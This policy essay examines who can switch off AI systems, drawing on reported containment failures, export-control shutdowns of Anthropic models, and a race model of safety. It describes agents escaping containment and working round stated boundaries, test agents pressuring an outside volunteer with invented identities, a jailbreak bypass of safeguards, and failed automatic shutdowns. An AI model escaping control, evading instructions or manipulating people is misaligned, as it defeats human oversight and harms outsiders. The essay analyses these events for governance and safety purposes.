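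On 20 September a research model escaped a restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot while working on a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

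OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. It also decided to abandon training the model involved and start a new run with better alignment measures. Only an owner can do that, but it is expensive because it discards the model instead of repairing it. On 28 September, the company said it was also delaying the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence and unauthorised behaviour are hard to separate, because an agent that keeps looking for ways round obstacles may treat a security rule as one more obstacle.

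OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had rebuilt its containment by October and was using its strongest models to look for weaknesses in it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from training to public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarizes them: training takes place offline, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a research job's output stops within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds start with the order, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem.

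A state with its own model would have the same powers to pause, isolate and retrain it. The state should also expect to have to build and test an off switch, because OpenAI owned the machines and still did not have a working one in September.

### Poor containment or disobedient models?

Woodward and Rogoyski object to the claim that OpenAI's models went rogue. They think it shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. In their account, the models followed their instructions, and the operators had not reliably enforced any boundaries.

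Woodward and Rogoyski were relying on OpenAI's July disclosure and on press coverage, and the investigation contradicts part of what they say. The instructions did contain a boundary, and the agents discussed it at length while working to get around it. But Woodward and Rogoyski are right that nothing enforced the boundary, and that the people who ran the test were responsible for enforcing it.

They argue that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure, even if it doesn't own a frontier model. This is encouraging for a state that runs its own model. The state would need to isolate its systems, give agents narrow and revocable permissions, and watch for runaway processes. These are familiar security tasks, and the state could pay to have most of them done.

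The other reading is that the models had acquired a tendency to break rules they understood when doing so could raise their score. One of the investigators leans toward this reading, calling the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If that is right, containment is necessary but won't be enough, because a state wants its model to act in the world. An AI agent that handles taxes has to open tax records and write to taxpayers, and containment can't stop it from misusing access it needs for its job. The state would then have to find better training methods, have a person approve each important action, or keep the model away from work where breaking a rule does serious harm.

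The evidence partly supports both readings, and a government can act on both. It can pay for good containment now while treating a model's good behavior under containment as weak evidence of how it will behave outside it.

The same month, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience while running a hacking exercise on its own research systems with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused.

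Woodward and Rogoyski's reading fits this case better. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think the task had no legitimate solution. But agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

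The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The name suggests a wish granted in a way nobody wanted. It fits the British agents, which pursued their task by means nobody had forbidden, but it fits OpenAI's agents less well because they also broke the wording of their instructions.

AISI's staff could end every run within an hour of the first alert because the models were running on AISI's own machines. But the misconduct had begun three days before that alert. Nobody was watching the test as it ran, so AISI's general security monitoring caught the misconduct instead. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said detection after the fact "will not be enough".

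### How far does alignment training carry over?

AISI explained that the instruction was missing because it had not been clear until then that models with alignment training needed one. Such training is meant to work even in situations it did not cover. Anthropic, whose model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI counted, has published some of the most useful evidence on how well this works.

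Some of it is encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. The training carried over to a different kind of situation, since giving advice is quite different from acting under temptation. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

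The more obvious method, training the model directly on cases like those in the test, improved its test scores but not its results in separate audits.

Suppose a ministry adapts an open-weight model for its tax office by training it on a few thousand examples of polite and lawful letters, then tests it on similar examples. The model might pass easily but handle disputes of a kind nobody thought to include no better than before. The ministry would own the weights, the examples and the test, and still be wrongly confident in the model.

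Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. (Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model.) This is compatible with the May results, which came from older models and whose most striking figure came from a single test. Some methods generalize better than others, but no owner can yet be confident that a given method has worked everywhere it matters.

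### Maven and the school in Minab

An owner can also lose control even if the model does not disobey. Maven is an American military system, supplied by the software company Palantir, that uses AI to help officers analyse intelligence and select targets. During the events described here, it reportedly ran Claude. The United States did not own every part of it, but the suppliers were American, American officers used it, and American law applied to all of them.

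The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the cause remains unsettled.

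If the reports of over-reliance are right, this was a passive loss of control. Officers had full authority to reject a target, but they trusted the system too much to use that authority well. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many teams may have worked at once, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single target. But careful checking at that rate would take a very large staff, and the temptation to accept the software's output must be strong.

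If Palantir is instead right that the fault lay in the intelligence, then a state failed to keep its own data up to date and passed it through a system that could turn an old record into a strike very quickly. Replacing a foreign supplier would not have helped in either case, because no foreign supplier was involved.

The suppliers don't know everything either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). The Pentagon is best placed to find out, but until it publishes its findings, the American public cannot tell whether its military had this system under control.

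### What ownership adds

The first advantage of ownership is access to evidence. METR and Redwood's investigators worked with OpenAI's consent. OpenAI defined the period they could examine, agreed the questions with them and could remove any non-public information from their report. A government investigating its own model could set its own questions, including how the behaviour arose in training.

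A government without that access may not learn of an incident until someone reports it. According to TechSpot, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics in June 2026, and the Australian authorities learned of it only in September. If an Australian ministry had owned the agent, it would have had the logs in June, but someone would still have had to read them to notice the incident.

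A country can have some control over an AI model without owning it. In a blog essay, *Sovereign AI: The Sixth Layer* (2026), Kelvin Chau argues that what matters is who controls a model's behaviour in use, and that a country can import a model while keeping control of the rules, tests and records. He is right that a good contract can provide logs of what a rented model did. But if the supplier withholds the weights and training records, the country lacks the means to examine the model's internal activity or retrain it.

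The other advantage is the power to order a shutdown, which depends more on jurisdiction than on ownership. OpenAI chose to pause its training in August and September. A government with authority over a developer could make such a pause compulsory, even if it owned no shares in the company. A government that rents a foreign model can block it at home but has little hope of making the developer stop a training run abroad. The developer's own government may have more success. In June 2026, for example, a US licensing order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide.

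Both advantages need preparation. The logs have to be stored where the model can't alter them, and staff have to rehearse shutting down the real system themselves, since the automatic shutdown may fail. Officials also need another way to do the work while the model is off. If a tax office can no longer process refunds by hand, its minister will be slow to use her legal power to stop the office's AI agent.

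## Is a foreign off switch a threat or a safeguard?

A foreign off switch is both a threat and a safeguard. A government that can withdraw a dangerous model worldwide can use the same legal powers, and the same company, to cut off a hospital in Lyon during a trade dispute. Customers therefore have good reason to want AI that no foreign government can switch off, but if they all get it, nobody will be able to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Both sides of the problem appeared in June 2026, when the United States used export controls to switch off a running AI model for the first time.

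### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same model, which Anthropic describes as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems, and released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards. These include classifiers (smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking).

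On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation.

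Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic failed to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models online.

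The alarm began with a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's case as described by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. In Sacks's account, the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

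Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the weaknesses minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others could check it by giving the same models the same task. If the result is right, the order removed very little danger, because attackers could have used another model. Officials still had some reason to be nervous, since a broader bypass of Fable 5 would have given the public abilities that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5's users.

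Politics made the government's motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, which doesn't suggest that officials were looking for a reason to stop it.

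On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which said Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his warning that he could change the list of approved organisations "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 remained until 30 June, when the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

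### Did Washington aim at Europe?

European politicians had warned for years that Washington could disable American technology remotely. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, as saying the "Anthropic kill switch" showed that technological sovereignty "was never abstract". Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member, said Europe needed its own models or would face "digital colonization", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was calmer and thought nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong not to diversify.

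The European Commission's first response was more careful than the headlines. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the models' hacking abilities a "shared challenge" and accepted that the risks needed attention, as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. But he said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, which leaves room for an off switch that treats Europeans fairly.

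In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, rejects the kill switch reading. Christakis argues that the government probably wanted the models offline for everyone and used export controls, which apply to foreigners, because they were the only tool immediately available. It reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily from all users, including Americans. When that failed, officials had no obvious power to order a recall inside the United States. American law has no recall power for AI like the one for medicines. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes mostly from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to compelling production than to stopping it.

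Christakis adds that this would have been a strange way to use an off switch against Europe, since Americans lost the models too. He describes the order as, in substance, the kind of AI safety enforcement Europe itself has called for, carried out with the wrong instrument and a bad process. Washington reportedly gave the company ninety minutes, kept its evidence secret and didn't warn its allies. He thinks the remedy is better governance, and that Europeans would harm their own cyber defence if they gave up such models in protest.

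Christakis is probably right about Washington's aim, though his case relies on press reports of private conversations. But most of the European argument doesn't depend on that aim being hostile. A bank in Milan that lost its best tool for finding software flaws was just as badly off even if Washington was thinking about China. Christakis agrees that the dependence is real and that one government's decision was enough to withdraw the models worldwide.

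### Which kind of control did the order use?

The order used the American state's power over an American company, which is national control. It divided people by nationality, although the stated worry was dangerous uses. It ended legal access for a French engineer protecting a hospital network but did not cover an American criminal who knew the bypass. It also covered foreign researchers at Anthropic. Rozenshtein points out that banning them could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

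Anthropic cut off everyone only because it could not reliably verify its users' nationality. If it could have, it could have kept both models running for Americans, including any who wanted to misuse them. The shutdown for all users, which looked most like a safety recall, therefore resulted from a gap in the company's records. AI companies now have a commercial reason to close that gap, since a firm that can verify nationality would lose only its foreign customers next time. The same order could then produce the division between Americans and foreigners that Europeans feared in June, without any change in the law or the US government's intentions.

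The episode is weaker evidence about human control than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. The danger was that people would misuse Fable 5, and nobody had reported that the model resisted correction or pursued a goal of its own. The episode has some connection to human control, because Anthropic was trying to make the model refuse certain requests and admits that no developer can yet do this perfectly. But removing customers' access is much easier than stopping an agent that is trying to keep running, so the quick withdrawal in June does not show that a future model would be equally easy to stop.

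It is also unclear whether Commerce had the power to issue the order. One of the rules the letter cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, but the order covered foreign people everywhere. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in Harvard Law Review, questions whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, because the user sees only answers, not the weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on many of those answers, a method called distillation. But for years the department had treated remote use of software as outside its export rules. On 23 June, an American customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

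The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, shows what a switch designed for human control might look like. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, including interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The trigger would not depend on nationality. The response would have to be proportionate, and the company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and could also go to court.

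The bill has gaps. It excludes incidents that occur in structured testing, so a company might argue that the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test, would not have counted. It gives foreign governments no part in the decision, although their hospitals and banks might depend on the system. It covers only companies that provide AI through hosted services, so it offers no way to stop copies that other people have downloaded and run themselves.

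### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models appeal to governments that fear a foreign off switch because they can be downloaded. Once a ministry has a model's weights on its own computers, neither the developer nor the developer's government can withdraw them. According to an essay from CEPA, a Washington think tank, no country can suddenly ban the use of such a model, and the June order made this more appealing. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the software firm Corridor, said that American firms were also rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign companies for open-weight models.

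The same property makes a mistake permanent. Suppose Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June and Amazon had found its bypass a few days later. Anthropic could still have trained the new classifier, but nobody running a private copy would have had to install it. A criminal would have run the model without any classifiers and could have trained it to stop refusing. A letter from the Commerce Department would have reached Anthropic and perhaps the large download sites, but not people abroad who already had a copy. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't know who has it, so it can't contact them the way a carmaker contacts the owners of a faulty car.

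This also matters when the model itself misbehaves. If researchers find that a widely copied model hides its actions from monitors in certain situations, the developer can publish a warning and a corrected version. Careful users will switch, but others will never hear of the problem, or will delay switching because they have built products on the old version.

Supporters of open weights reply that outsiders can inspect such models and run them in isolation. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, says in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that the trend against open models makes it harder to audit AI independently. The council also suspects that large companies exaggerate the dangers to keep the technology, and the revenue, for themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint statement of 24 July in which Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable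 as those attackers use. The signatories also said that a few closed models create single points of failure that outsiders can't examine.

A ministry that has a model's weights can test and isolate its own copy, and no supplier can change that copy without notice. These are good arguments for letting it have them, and for that ministry an open-weight model may offer better human control than a rented one.

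But isolating the ministry's copy does nothing to control a copy that a criminal runs with full internet access, and careless and malicious users are the ones who make a recall necessary. Inspection is also limited, because outside researchers may find a flaw that the developer missed but can't remove it from copies already in use. In joint British and American testing in July, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting hacking operations, and its developer was due to publish the weights by the end of that month.

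Whether to publish therefore depends on the model. If a model adds little to what attackers can already do, the benefits of inspection and secure access probably outweigh the loss of the ability to recall it. If a model could give unskilled people a new way to do serious harm, or has shown signs of resisting correction, the harm from one bad release could outweigh the benefits of many harmless ones. But developers have to decide before release, when they know least about how people will use the model.

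Open weights also give a country less independence than they seem to. Nobody can revoke a model that has already been released, but its developer can keep later ones private. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer reports speculation that Chinese companies will have to stop publishing their best models, because training costs keep rising and more powerful models are riskier to release. Rebecca Arcesati mentions press reports that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that Washington was considering its own limits on the use of these models. They advise governments to keep lawful copies of the weights and the means to run them, instead of relying on a download site.

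Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, finds it unclear whether the Chinese discussion of export controls comes from concern about how the models might behave or about technology and know-how leaking abroad. If Beijing required export licences, officials could use them to hold back a model that failed safety tests, or to withhold the best models from a country they wanted to punish. A customer overseas could not know in advance how officials would use this power.

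### Chips as a lever

Chips are easier to control than weights because nobody can copy them like a file. They come from a few factories, fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. A government trying to stop a dangerous training run could locate the building more easily than a file. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a proposal to use physical control over hardware this way, since a computer program would have trouble preventing it.

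The US AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued on 13 January 2025, shows how such leverage might work. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes the rule's two targets as AI models and large clusters of chips. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none, and all other countries faced a cap on the computing power they could import.

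It also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations, meaning the total number of calculations used to train the model. To see why chips matter at this scale, suppose that one chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second. The training time for N chips is

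time = 10²⁶ / (N × 10¹⁵) seconds

Training such a model would take more than 3,000 years on one chip, or about 116 days on 10,000 chips. Anyone who wants to train one in a reasonable time therefore needs thousands of advanced chips, and whoever controls chip sales will probably notice. However, better training methods reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability, so over time more models with that ability fall below a fixed threshold.

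The rule left open-weight models uncontrolled, which was sensible, since a licence requirement can't bring back a published file. Allies in the middle group objected to the caps. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*. By the summer of 2026, no replacement was in place.

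A cap on chips limits how much AI a country can build, however careful or reckless its developers are. It becomes a tool of human control only if it is tied to safety conditions, such as allowing larger clusters where developers let inspectors examine their training runs. But the American controls of October 2022, which restricted chip sales to China, were part of a policy meant to slow one competitor and help another. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes them as the defensive half of that policy. The offensive half was promoting American companies' pursuit of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.

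China has responded by trying to localise nearly every major part of the chip supply chain, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but the controls made that goal more urgent. If it succeeds, it will be safe from an American cut-off, but the United States will have lost its simplest way to enforce a limit on training dangerous models in China. Any such limit would then need Beijing's agreement.

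Washington has also loosened its controls on chip exports. It used to presume that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but now reviews them case by case, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. One argument for such sales is that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will be slower to replace them, so the United States will keep its leverage longer. But each sale also gives those developers more of the computing power that the controls were supposed to limit. A former American official found it "absurd" that Washington would export advanced chips to China while preventing Canadians from using a model inside the United States.

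Location checks, which would reveal whether a chip has been smuggled, have caused a related dispute. In one design, a server at a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Singapore receives the answer within 10 milliseconds of sending the question, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in Shanghai.

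American legislators proposed compulsory checks of some kind in the Chip Security Act of May 2025. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market, and pointed to American calls for tracking. Nvidia replied in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (August 2025), that its chips contained none of these and that adding them would help hackers.

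A location check differs from an off switch because a chip could respond to the server without accepting any commands. But a buyer in Beijing cannot easily verify that the hardware does only what the seller says. The check also shows only where a chip is. It can catch a smuggler, but inspectors would need other evidence to tell whether the chip was training a dangerous model or predicting the weather.

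### Why using a chokepoint weakens it

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed the theory of weaponised interdependence to explain how states exploit such positions. Many global networks have a few central hubs. Banks around the world, for example, depend on one main messaging system for international payments. A state with authority over a hub can watch the traffic through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI, where a few companies and their cloud services are the hub, and treat the June order as an example of the chokepoint effect.

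Shutting others out gives them a reason to leave. A government will want its own alternative if

p × L > C

where p is the chance it sees of a cut-off over the life of the investment, L is the damage a cut-off would do and C is the extra cost of independence. Suppose L is €40 billion and C is €2 billion. The alternative is then worth building if p is above 5%. A finance minister who thought the chance was 2% on 11 June would have kept renting American models. If she thought it was 10% a week later, she would start to build.

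Once her country has a working alternative, its neighbours can share it, so their C falls and some of them leave too. The hub then has fewer customers, and its government can reach fewer systems in an emergency. If Washington could once have withdrawn a dangerous type of model from nine-tenths of its users but can now reach only half, the other half will keep running it. Washington may have lost that reach by responding to a bypass that, if Anthropic is right, exposed no capability that other models lacked.

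A government can lose customers without cutting anyone off, as happened with satellite navigation. For years, the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate than the military one. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia brought its GLONASS system back into full use and China developed one called BeiDou. Together these alternatives to GPS cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that assurances are never fully credible when one state controls something the whole world needs.

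For AI, this means restraint alone won't preserve a safety lever, because p would still be well above zero even if Washington promised never to repeat the June order. But the comparison has limits. A phone can find its position more accurately by using GPS and Galileo together, so duplication has some benefit for everyone and makes neither system more dangerous. A second source of powerful AI also gives users more choice, but it can keep supplying a dangerous capability after the first source has withdrawn it.

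Cost is another difference. Europe could afford its own satellites, but the cost of training a frontier model has been growing by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 each year, so most countries can't replace American models by building equally capable ones. They can switch to smaller domestic models or to Chinese open-weight models, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that many who switch will choose Chinese products. That would be bad for Washington on both counts, because it would lose influence over those customers and nobody could recall many of the models they adopted.

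There is still little evidence that the June order drove customers away. France cited the episode when it announced it was replacing the American data company Palantir with a domestic firm, according to Tom's Hardware. But the European Commission had published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order, as Nolan (2026) notes in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. One part of that package aimed to ensure that no supplier held a "kill switch" over sensitive public work, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. The order increased support for these existing plans.

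### What would make a shared off switch acceptable?

In the inequality above, p includes every kind of cut-off, fair or unfair. A customer has little reason to fear a cut-off it would have chosen itself. If a model is helping intruders get into power stations, the French government will want it offline as much as the American government does. So a switch becomes more acceptable as it becomes harder for its holder to use it for cut-offs the customer wouldn't want. Better procedures would also lower L by giving customers some warning and time to move to a fallback system.

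Published criteria would be a start, because in June nobody outside the government could say what would count as a sufficient danger. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since proposed rating each bypass on four scales: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score very low on the first scale, since weaker models could do the same things. A bypass that opened up all of Mythos 5's abilities with a single prompt would score high on at least the first three.

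The proposal is useful, but companies wrote it and it deals only with misuse. A shared switch would also need criteria for models that deceive monitors or resist shutdown, and the list of incidents in Lieu's bill could serve as a first draft of these criteria.

Someone other than the government that owns the switch should also see the evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government assesses frontier models itself, through a testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Britain's AI Security Institute had also tested Fable 5's safeguards before release. Washington could have shown the British testers its evidence within hours, yet Britain lost access along with everyone else.

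Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for something similar a few days before the order. He argued that governments should be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment", with protection against political favouritism. That protection would benefit Anthropic, but it would also benefit the company's foreign customers, who lost access in a dispute between Anthropic and the US government.

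Another safeguard is a rule that a safety shutdown must apply to domestic users too. Ordering one would then hurt politicians at home and so make the order more believable. In June a shutdown applied to domestic users by accident, which made Christakis's reading plausible. Writing the rule into law would stop nationality checks from undoing this safeguard. The law could still make exceptions for defenders, as in the letter of 26 June, provided that allied hospitals and banks could qualify on the same terms as American ones.

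European leaders have so far concentrated on access. At the G7 summit on 17 June, Emmanuel Macron led talks on deploying the most advanced models through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). A place on a list of trusted partners would help France, but France would still depend on Washington's goodwill as long as one minister there can remove names at any time. Hosting the models in Europe wouldn't solve this. The French AI and Digital Council says data centres on French soil might strengthen France's negotiating position but would not prevent a cut-off of American services.

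Sharing the decision itself is harder, because the outcome depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose five governments hold keys and any one of them can stop a model. If each has a 2% chance of wrongly stopping it in a given year, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown that year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. If all five have to agree, wrongful shutdowns almost disappear. But if each has a 90% chance of recognising a real danger in time, the chance that all five do is only 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

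A reasonable compromise would let any one government order a short stop, perhaps for three days, and require a majority to extend it. This would limit the damage from a hasty or malicious order, and a government could respond to a real emergency without waiting for a meeting. The United States would give up some power over its own companies, which it may refuse to do. In return, its allies would have less reason to build or buy models outside its control.

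Such an arrangement might work among allies, who already share intelligence and test models together. Rivals would need more proof. China is unlikely to accept an American switch on any terms, and Washington would not accept a Chinese one. Each could instead agree to stop its own developers under the same conditions and let the other check. Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, described an off switch this way to Canadian members of parliament, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He meant the technical, institutional and legal means to make, verify and enforce an agreement to stop, not a button that ends all AI development, and he said the world did not have those means yet.

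Chips could help with the checking, even after China makes its own, as long as large training runs need large, visible data centres. But even by agreement, governments could not recall weights that a developer had already published, so for open-weight models they would have to examine the evidence and decide before release.

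## Do more national AI developers make loss of control more likely?

More national AI developers make loss of control more likely if they can compete at the frontier. Each new rival gives the others a reason to cut corners on safety, and its own systems might also escape control. But most national programmes are far behind the frontier, so a few American companies and their Chinese competitors probably account for nearly all of this risk at present. A country adds little to the risk by training a modest model so that foreign suppliers can't cut off its access to AI.

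### A race to build the first powerful AI

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model the racing argument mathematically. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability level minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works as intended with a probability equal to that team's safety level. Otherwise, everyone suffers a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore creates a 30% risk of disaster, however careful the other teams were.

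The teams' willingness to take risks depends on their enmity, e. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds and 0 after a disaster. Enmity ranges from 0, where the teams don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The answer also depends on m, the weight of capability relative to skimping on precautions. The model spreads the teams' capabilities evenly between 0 and m. If m is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that skimping rarely changes the winner. If m is small, a mediocre team can win by taking fewer precautions than the others.

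If no team knows anybody's capability, even its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this kind of ignorance, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, d. Its chance of winning rises by d/m, regardless of the number of teams. Winning is worth s − s(1 − e), or s·e, more than losing to a rival with the same safety level, so the expected gain from skimping is d·s·e/m. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail. The expected cost is d/n. The teams have no reason to change their safety level when the gain equals the cost:

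s·e/m = 1/n, so s = m/(n·e)

Since safety can't exceed 1, s = min(1, m/(n·e)), and the risk of disaster is 1 − s. With m = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 0 for two teams, 33% for three and 60% for five.

A race with more teams is more dangerous because each team is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning suffers from skimping on safety only one time in five, but it gains as much from skimping as it would in a race between two teams.

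### What the teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these risks of disaster, again with m = 1 and e = 0.5:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more care if it is strong, because it expects to win anyway. A weak team skimps on safety because it has little to lose, since it will probably win only if all its rivals are even weaker. The danger is greatest when every team happens to be weak.

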